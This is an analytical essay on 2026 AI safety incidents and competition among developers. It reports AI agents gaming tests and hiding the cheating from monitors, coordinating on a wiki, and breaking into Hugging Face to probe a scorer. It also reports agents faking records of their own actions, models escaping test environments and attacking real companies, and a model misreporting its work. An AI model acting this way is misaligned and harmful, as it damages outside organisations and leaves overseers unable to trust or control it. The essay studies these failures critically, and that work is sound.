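In May 2026 OpenAI's agents started writing on DseWiki, a little-used German website about programming that anyone can edit. For about two months they used it as a message board, sharing ways to cheat in OpenAI's tests and hide the cheating from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found about 18,000 posts, and Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, according to the technology site tbreak. When the wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

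The activity stopped suddenly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the wiki, so the researchers think the company found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that unnamed employees had known for weeks and said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' complaint was about executives. A spokesperson also said that the wiki had nothing to do with the later attack on Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report about it (ICTbusiness, *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*).

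That attack came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The tests included tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used another message board to help one another cheat between July 7 and 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

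*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed this the next day.

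### What Anthropic and others found

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, the first in April. In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by publication had not noticed anything.

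Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they mostly treated real companies as part of the exercise. Once they had signs that the targets were real, the newest of the three models stopped, but Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised a real company's systems and kept attacking them. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to a fault in the models. That assessment is fair for the newest model but lenient on Opus 4.7.

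Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests before release, as Sabin reported. On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). These were milder than the Hugging Face attack. In one, a model invented earnings data it could not find, and in others, models uploaded files to public websites without first getting permission. By then METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

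### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three chances to notice the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
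| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | The security team repaired the service and closed some gaps, and the tests resumed |

In a letter to OpenAI, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had let the tests continue after the alerts in both June and July. The complaint is a little unfair about July, when OpenAI treated the crash as a security incident and rebuilt the service, though it didn't understand what the agents had been doing with it.

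OpenAI admitted the failure on August 26 in two documents with slightly different wording. Its technical report, as quoted by Sabin, states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could", which concedes a mistake rather than a missed opportunity.

According to the summary, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs with a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not use the system on these tests. The company later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

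OpenAI had reduced the models' other safeguards on purpose. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first announcement that it wanted to measure the models' full ability. That is a good reason to switch off refusals, since they would hide how well a model can hack, but not to leave off monitoring. A program that only watches a model and alerts staff does not make the model worse at its task.

### An outside review with narrow terms

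OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own report is 37. Three researchers, including Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of their summary. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

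The reviewers found that agents had worked out a way to cheat on every task within four hours. Many then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject it. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some also faked records of their own actions, although the reviewers thought agents rarely set out to deceive people.

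The review did not address whether haste played a part, because OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, mostly in the week of July 7 to 13, and excluded the company's safeguards and response. The reviewers therefore did not investigate why the monitoring was off or why staff let the test continue in June.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that these terms ruled out a truly independent investigation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access (Nolan quotes both). But according to a commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit and invited the reviewers back twice when they needed more data. Greenblatt called the release of the agents' raw reasoning an "excellent precedent". The release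 was generous by industry standards, but outsiders learned much more from it about the agents than about the company.

### The employees who asked for better monitoring

The best evidence of haste is in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a September 29 New York Times report. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on schedule. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures.

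The reporters had seen messages from the time, which makes this better evidence than most accounts of rushed testing. The exchange also links a release schedule to a particular precaution, and OpenAI later confirmed in its own report that monitoring was missing and would have helped. In the GPT-4o case of 2024, by contrast, OpenAI admitted that a deadline had left less time for its tests, but nobody found that the tests had missed anything.

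The executives' answer does not fully explain the attack. They were talking about models that OpenAI planned to release, but an internal research model that the company never meant to sell did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. A habit of rushing probably affected tests of both kinds of model, but the published accounts do not say that this test was left unwatched because of a deadline.

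The executives also gave a schedule as their reason and did not mention a competitor. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of Abundant Security, did mention competition. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a laboratory that had grown extremely fast in four years and cared more about beating rivals than about strengthening its own systems. Saxe was judging from outside, and he described two causes, growth and competition.

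Marcus (2026) was more certain in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Under the subtitle "They raced ahead, anyway", he blamed a "greedy company" and called for new management. His anger is understandable, but the emails show only that the company was in a hurry, not whether its rivals were the reason.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has channels for employees to raise concerns, and acts immediately when outside researchers report weaknesses. But some of those researchers told The New York Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed employees' internal messages and could have exposed customers' chats. Pusateri conceded that the company needed to improve its safety work faster and said it had slowed some of its research.

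In its first announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Armstrong and his colleagues based their 2013 model on the assumption that precautions slow a developer down, and OpenAI's statement is a small piece of evidence for that assumption.

### Whether haste is the best explanation

Three days after the disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested instead that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure everything they could do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). If so, even a company that was not rushing could have built a test environment that was too weak, because it did not know how strong the environment had to be.

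This explains how the agents got out better than why nobody stopped them, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents on the internet in May, seven weeks before the company found out about the attack. Many security experts also thought that basic precautions would have prevented many of the incidents, according to Fried and Sabin. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected, but that there were also "things internally that we can change and improve".

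Anthropic's incidents look more like ordinary carelessness. The company and its contractor, Irregular, misunderstood each other about whether the test machines had internet access. Anthropic admitted that checking the connections beforehand or watching the tests as they ran would have helped. No one has reported that a launch date prevented the company from doing either.

Google has disclosed a similar escape, according to 杨, so at least four leading developers have now had one. Competition could have made them all careless, or they could have faced a new kind of risk that nobody had learned to handle. The differences between the companies are more informative. OpenAI had the most incidents and some of the most troubling, according to The New York Times. Competition alone cannot explain that difference, and OpenAI may also have searched harder or disclosed more than the others.

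OpenAI's failure, disclosed on July 21, made Anthropic more careful, at least for a time. This goes against the idea of a race to the bottom. Anthropic went through its own records when it could easily have presented itself as the safer company. It stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs, and published its mistakes a week later.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins suspected that OpenAI's announcement was a form of advertising, since it described the models' hacking skills at some length. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* he called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His suspicion is less convincing because OpenAI was less eager to announce what its agents had done on the German wiki.

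### Three dismissals and a resignation

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

OpenAI accused the three dismissed employees of mishandling sensitive information and "breaking the trust essential to our work". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules, but gave no details. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

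The three replied in a joint letter on October 8. They denied leaking concerns about Astra, OpenAI's newest model, to the news site The Information, and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, in a conversation but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its technical staff to remove it when she no longer needed it.

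Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. A company that holds dangerous technology has to enforce its secrecy rules, and employees can break those rules even while working on an important investigation. But OpenAI has not published the evidence, and if Korbak's account is accurate, the company's stated reasons for the dismissals differ from its private ones. The three have a good case that the dismissals will discourage others, whatever the reason for them. Most of what the public knows about rushed testing at OpenAI has come from employees, who now have more reason to keep quiet. The three also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict what outside auditors may see.

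David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, also resigned that week after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that iterative deployment is really trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

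Robinson raises a serious objection to OpenAI's argument that releasing ChatGPT early would help it find faults while the models were weak. By July 2026 the models were strong enough to break into another company's systems, and OpenAI was still discovering some faults after they had caused damage.

### Harm without a launch

In these cases, the harm to outsiders came from models that were still in the laboratory, or from tests of a model's abilities that ran separately from anything customers used. The attacks are therefore weak evidence that companies release unsafe products, which is what people who worry about a race among AI companies usually have in mind. OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, and found that they could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into computer infrastructure. Anthropic said that its usual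 safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

But the attacks also show that more testing before deployment, the usual remedy for rushed releases, can itself be dangerous. A company could test a model for six months, satisfy critics who judge testing by its length, and still let the model escape because nobody was monitoring it. For tests like these, containment and monitoring matter at least as much as length.

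Competition can also affect safety when no product launch is involved. Companies use internal models to do research and to learn how to build the next ones, and a company that runs these experiments faster may get ahead. The 2023 pause letter covered this danger better than the White House commitments did, because it applied to training rather than release.

It is debatable whether OpenAI lost control of its agents, because it could have ended the tests at any time. It began ending them on July 19, the day a security alert led it to investigate. By then the agents had been using their rebuilt message board for 11 days, and OpenAI could not promptly stop what it had not noticed. This was a real but short loss of control, and it lasted as long as it did mostly because OpenAI was not looking. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level that "could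 allow for real loss of control".

### The European inquiry and the research exemption

The European Commission is examining whether OpenAI and Anthropic broke the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information in October, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

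Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also asked whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent the companies requests and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

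The Act's exemption for research is the main legal obstacle. Some lawyers think the Act does not apply because both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act is hardest to apply to the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to put it on the market.

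The duty to report accidents has the same problem. The Act gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the most severe. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that this rule may not cover a model that stays inside the company. The Commission has confirmed that it received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but did not say when. American law does not require such reports. OpenAI now promises to disclose clear cases within six business days, but it can withdraw this voluntary promise.

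One sensible reason to exempt research is that regulators want companies to find out whether their models can hack, and a company that could be fined whenever such a test goes wrong might test less. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's research, and a law that protects the public from products should probably also protect it from experiments. The Commission could let companies choose their tests while requiring them to contain the models, watch them and report any escape.

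If the exemption covers these attacks, each company will decide how much to spend on containment, and a company in a hurry could save time by doing less of it without breaking EU law. A common requirement would remove that advantage, as long as the Commission can inspect companies' private tests, most of which are run outside Europe.

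## Products delayed, restricted or withheld

AI companies have several times held back working models that people wanted to use, so competition does not always force them to release products as soon as they can. How much each case weakens the concern about a race depends on what the company gave up and whether a rival was selling something similar at the time.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fluent English. The company at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5. Outside researchers used the time to study how convincing the text was and how to detect it. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

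The 2019 delay did OpenAI very little harm, because the company was not yet selling AI products and had no customers to lose. The delay attracted publicity, and some researchers called it a publicity stunt. It also kept the technology from the public for only about six months, since two graduate students at Brown University published their own full-sized copy that August, built with roughly $50,000 worth of computing power.

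Anthropic gave up more by delaying its chatbot, Claude. It finished the first version in 2022 and released it in 2023, according to a timeline in *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP* (2025). Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had chosen to use the model for safety research first. By the time it put Claude on sale that month, ChatGPT had been public for three and a half months and had tens of millions of users. An earlier launch might have made Anthropic the best-known AI company, which is why Toner and her co-authors counted the lost revenue as a costly signal. Anthropic was also small and might have struggled to serve many users, so caution may not have been its only reason for the delay.

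Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot did not prevent a race. The Atlantic reported that rumours Anthropic was building one reached OpenAI in autumn 2022, shortly before OpenAI's leaders ordered the launch of ChatGPT. If the rumours influenced them, Anthropic put pressure on a rival with a product it had chosen not to sell. Holding back in private does little to reassure competitors, who know only that the product exists and could be released at any time.

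### GPT-4 and the voice-cloning tool

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. According to the model's system card, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, with help from more than 50 outside experts. OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between developers. They predicted that a quieter launch would reduce this effect, as would waiting another six months, which OpenAI did not do.

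OpenAI did delay GPT-4, but not for everyone. Microsoft had already tried the model on users in India, and Bing Chat had been running on it for five weeks when OpenAI released it under its own name. OpenAI could also wait more easily because it already had ChatGPT to offer and Google had not yet opened Bard to the public. Two years later, when several rivals had comparable models, testers said they had only days to examine OpenAI's o3. The contrast fits the view that a company takes more care when it is well ahead, although better testing software explains part of the difference.

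OpenAI held back its voice-cloning tool, Voice Engine, for much longer. The tool can imitate a voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 but did not describe it publicly until March 2024, two months after the fake Biden robocall. It then offered the tool only to a small group of partners, such as a company that makes communication devices for disabled people. The partners had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners the voice was artificial. A year later, the tool was still not available to the public.

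Here a rival really was selling the same thing. ElevenLabs, a start-up that specialises in artificial voices, had offered cloning to the public since early 2023, and the maker of the robocall used its software. OpenAI gave up a market to a competitor for at least two years because of disinformation, the harm that competition should make companies most willing to overlook, since it falls mainly on other people. However, the lost business was small for a company of OpenAI's size, and OpenAI kept the most profitable use by selling ready-made voices and building them into ChatGPT. It also avoided blame for any future robocall made with its software, which would have damaged a famous company more than a start-up. Google had been cautious with LaMDA for a similar reason.

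### Anthropic's limits on Mythos

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. A researcher had urged an early version to escape from an isolated computer and find a way to send a message. Mythos did so and, without being asked, also worked out a way to gain broad internet access, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026).

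Anthropic had a good safety reason for restricting a model like this. If defenders get it first, they can find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers have the same help. But somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and the restriction can leave some people less able to protect themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said that the victims of such an attack need powerful tools "within hours or even minutes" and can't wait for a developer to approve an application.

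Government pressure also affected releases that year. Washington considered limiting foreign access to two later Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but dropped the idea after Anthropic added safeguards. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI spent weeks discussing its own new models with officials before releasing them widely. Both companies accepted some delay or restriction at about the same time, and complying is much less of a disadvantage when officials make the same demand of every leading developer. Limited access can also have commercial benefits. A highly capable model is expensive to run, so a company may prefer to offer it first to a few large customers, and news that a model is too dangerous for the public is also effective publicity.

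### OpenAI's pauses in training

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to slow its internal training work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the pause as covering only some of the company's training.

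OpenAI paused frontier model training again on September 25. Five days earlier, an agent assigned to look up information had found a gap in its test environment's network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. The escape was milder than July's, and OpenAI handled it much better. Its monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff stepped in about three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) from the Chinese news site 千龙网. In July, the agents had used their rebuilt message board for 11 days. OpenAI abandoned the training run and planned to start a new one with more work on the model's behaviour.

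OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again.

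A training pause delays every later model, but OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its other products running and continued to earn money from them. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, moved about 150 engineers from product work to safety and reliability and stopped some non-essential training, according to 千龙网.

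At the time of the September pause, members of Congress and outside experts were pressing the companies to slow down, and OpenAI had reason to fear how they would respond to another serious escape. Pressure from the White House cannot explain the pause, because President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

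On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

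Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had got worse in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe. Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

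This case is the best single piece of evidence against the claim that competition makes developers neglect safety. OpenAI had a nearly finished product more capable than anything it sold, and a competitor was overtaking it. Its researchers tested the model and objected to what they found, and the company did what they asked. Google's reviewers had asked for the same thing with Bard in 2023 and did not get it.

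Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was easier for OpenAI than it looks, though, because customers already had plenty of new models to choose from. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so customers waited only weeks longer than planned for an improvement.

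The cancellation also served OpenAI's commercial interests as well as safety, because a business that lets an agent handle its email and accounts does not want one that misreports its own actions. The decision would have been a harder test of OpenAI's priorities if the fault had harmed only people other than its customers, as a talent for writing propaganda would. Concern for its reputation probably contributed, since the company announced the decision after a summer of embarrassing incidents and one day before Brockman was due at a White House meeting on AI safety. Jain's reasons may still have been sincere, but the case is a poor guide to what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that was popular, profitable and reliable for its customers.

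### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his company tries to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", and he calls the result a race to the top.

Amodei described how the race to the top works in a second essay that November. When researchers choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom, and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it.

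The mechanism is believable because skilled researchers are scarce, can change employers easily, and can judge a developer's safety work better than most customers can. But Amodei is the only source for these conversations, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves the others.

The history of safety frameworks gives him some independent support. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. The same month, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, as Open Philanthropy noted in a call for research. The frameworks also have similar contents. They name dangers in advance, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

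Governments organised the Seoul summit, so competition for staff cannot be the only reason companies made safety commitments there. Companies that copy Anthropic's safety commitments may also copy its retreats from them, such as its decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

A better example came from OpenAI. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how good its models were after the first stage of training. Developers had almost never disclosed such measurements, and Pachocki acknowledged that these showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who had refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI, thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic and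 Google to do the same. Anthropic published its own figures 12 days after OpenAI.

### Whether business customers pay for safety

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, which have more reason than private users to care about reliability. In its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 32% of the market for language models among large organisations, ahead of OpenAI with 25%, down from about 50% at the end of 2023. Menlo Ventures owns part of Anthropic, so its estimates deserve some caution, but OpenAI's later anxiety about its rival suggests that Anthropic was indeed gaining on it.

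The figures show that a company with a reputation for caution does not have to lose, but they do not establish that the reputation won the customers. The same report attributed much of Anthropic's growth to programming, where it put Claude's share at 42%, and a software company may choose Claude simply because it writes better code.

Businesses also want a model that is safe for them to use, one that keeps their data private, follows instructions and does not embarrass them, and they can switch if it fails. They have much less reason to pay extra for tests of whether the model could help someone else build a weapon. Competition for business customers could therefore make models more dependable without making them less dangerous to other people. The people who left ChatGPT for Claude over OpenAI's military contract cared about harm to others, but there is no sign that many corporate buyers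 share that concern.

### A reason to stay in the race

The argument for a race to the top can also justify almost any amount of racing. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic therefore has a safety reason to build the most capable models, but building them gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

Anthropic seems to have grown more comfortable over time with launches that advance the frontier. In its early years, Amodei reportedly gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch, although the company never made this a firm public promise. By September 2026, Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objected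 to letting the industry police itself, especially if the company that was ahead led the effort.

Amodei would reply that someone will build the models anyway. He thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology will do a great deal of good. He believes that the overall risk from AI is lower than it would have been without Anthropic. Nobody can check this, because if Anthropic had never been founded, its researchers might have made OpenAI more careful from within, or the leading companies might have faced one less rival.

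The theory is also hard to disprove, because Anthropic could say it was setting an example when it held back Claude in 2022 and gaining influence when it later took the lead. A more useful test is whether rivals give up the same thing after Anthropic does. The exchange of training figures passes that test, and the 2026 slowdown might too if it lasts.

### OpenAI's proposal of November 30

Altman and Brockman made their proposal for joint limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still credited competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. But they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than surrender human control to it. They proposed two principles:

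- Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.
- To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

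A limit needs a measurement, and they endorsed one that Pachocki had suggested the week before. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. They can then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability p, its loss on that piece is −ln p, which is small when the model was confident and right. The average over the whole text is the pretraining loss, and perplexity is another way of writing it:

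perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model that always gives the correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options. If the probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage, and that later techniques mainly harness it. A limit on perplexity would set a floor that no developer could go below until it had met the agreed safety conditions.

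The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That criticism is accurate in practice until somebody sets a number, though it is harsh, because a limit that moves only when safeguards improve would still bind a developer whose safeguards had not improved.

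### Kaplan's reply of December 4

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measurements. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, saw serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss depends only on pretraining, but much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

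Kaplan's best evidence came from OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the main figures, in which a lower loss means better prediction and a higher score means a more capable finished model:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

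A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss ranged from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz also found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built most of what they had built by the end of 2025.

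A limit on pretraining could even make models less safe. Developers would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways its makers did not intend. This objection is serious because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to trick a scorer. It would also be difficult to compare companies, because each measures loss on its own text and in its own units.

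A limit on perplexity would still have some effect. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that downloadable models whose perplexity stayed the same improved 52% as fast as the best downloadable models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, since developers under a real limit would look much harder for ways around it. The limit would therefore be useful only in combination with other policies.

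Kaplan proposed that developers combine several measures. They would measure how capable a model is once all its training is finished, test whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors stationed inside the companies would check the results on models that outsiders cannot use. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to agree on. OpenAI's measure has the advantage that two companies have already published it.

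### What the companies say they can do alone

Amodei's September plan distinguishes steps a company can take alone from those that need others. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Amodei wrote that limiting the pace of progress requires coordination across the industry, some of which is legally difficult and needs government support. The last step, an understanding with authoritarian states, requires diplomacy.

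OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in September that AI laboratories could not deal with the risks alone, according to Outlook Business, and called for common standards and closer cooperation with governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported his more specific proposal in November. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already suggested in a 2023 post on governing superintelligence that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, but OpenAI kept improving its models for the next three years without such an agreement.

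The companies have done a little more on their own than these statements suggest. Faisal reported that in late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because it was concerned about AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI stopped training twice in three months. But these delays lasted only weeks or months, both companies kept selling their existing models, and neither has offered to stay behind its rivals indefinitely. Their leaders evidently believe that competition limits how careful they can be.

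That belief should be taken seriously because the people who hold it make the decisions. It is also convenient for them, since it makes rivals and governments responsible for whatever their company does not do. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on its own, and the published accounts mention no loss of customers, which suggests that the leaders may have more freedom than they think.

Competition also limits what the companies are willing to reveal. Anthropic let METR assess how far AI was accelerating the company's own research in October 2026, but removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety justification,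 but any company with trade secrets would also benefit from it. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say what kinds of evidence were missing. An agreement on limits would probably have to rely on evaluators in METR's position, who can see a company's figures without passing them to its rivals.
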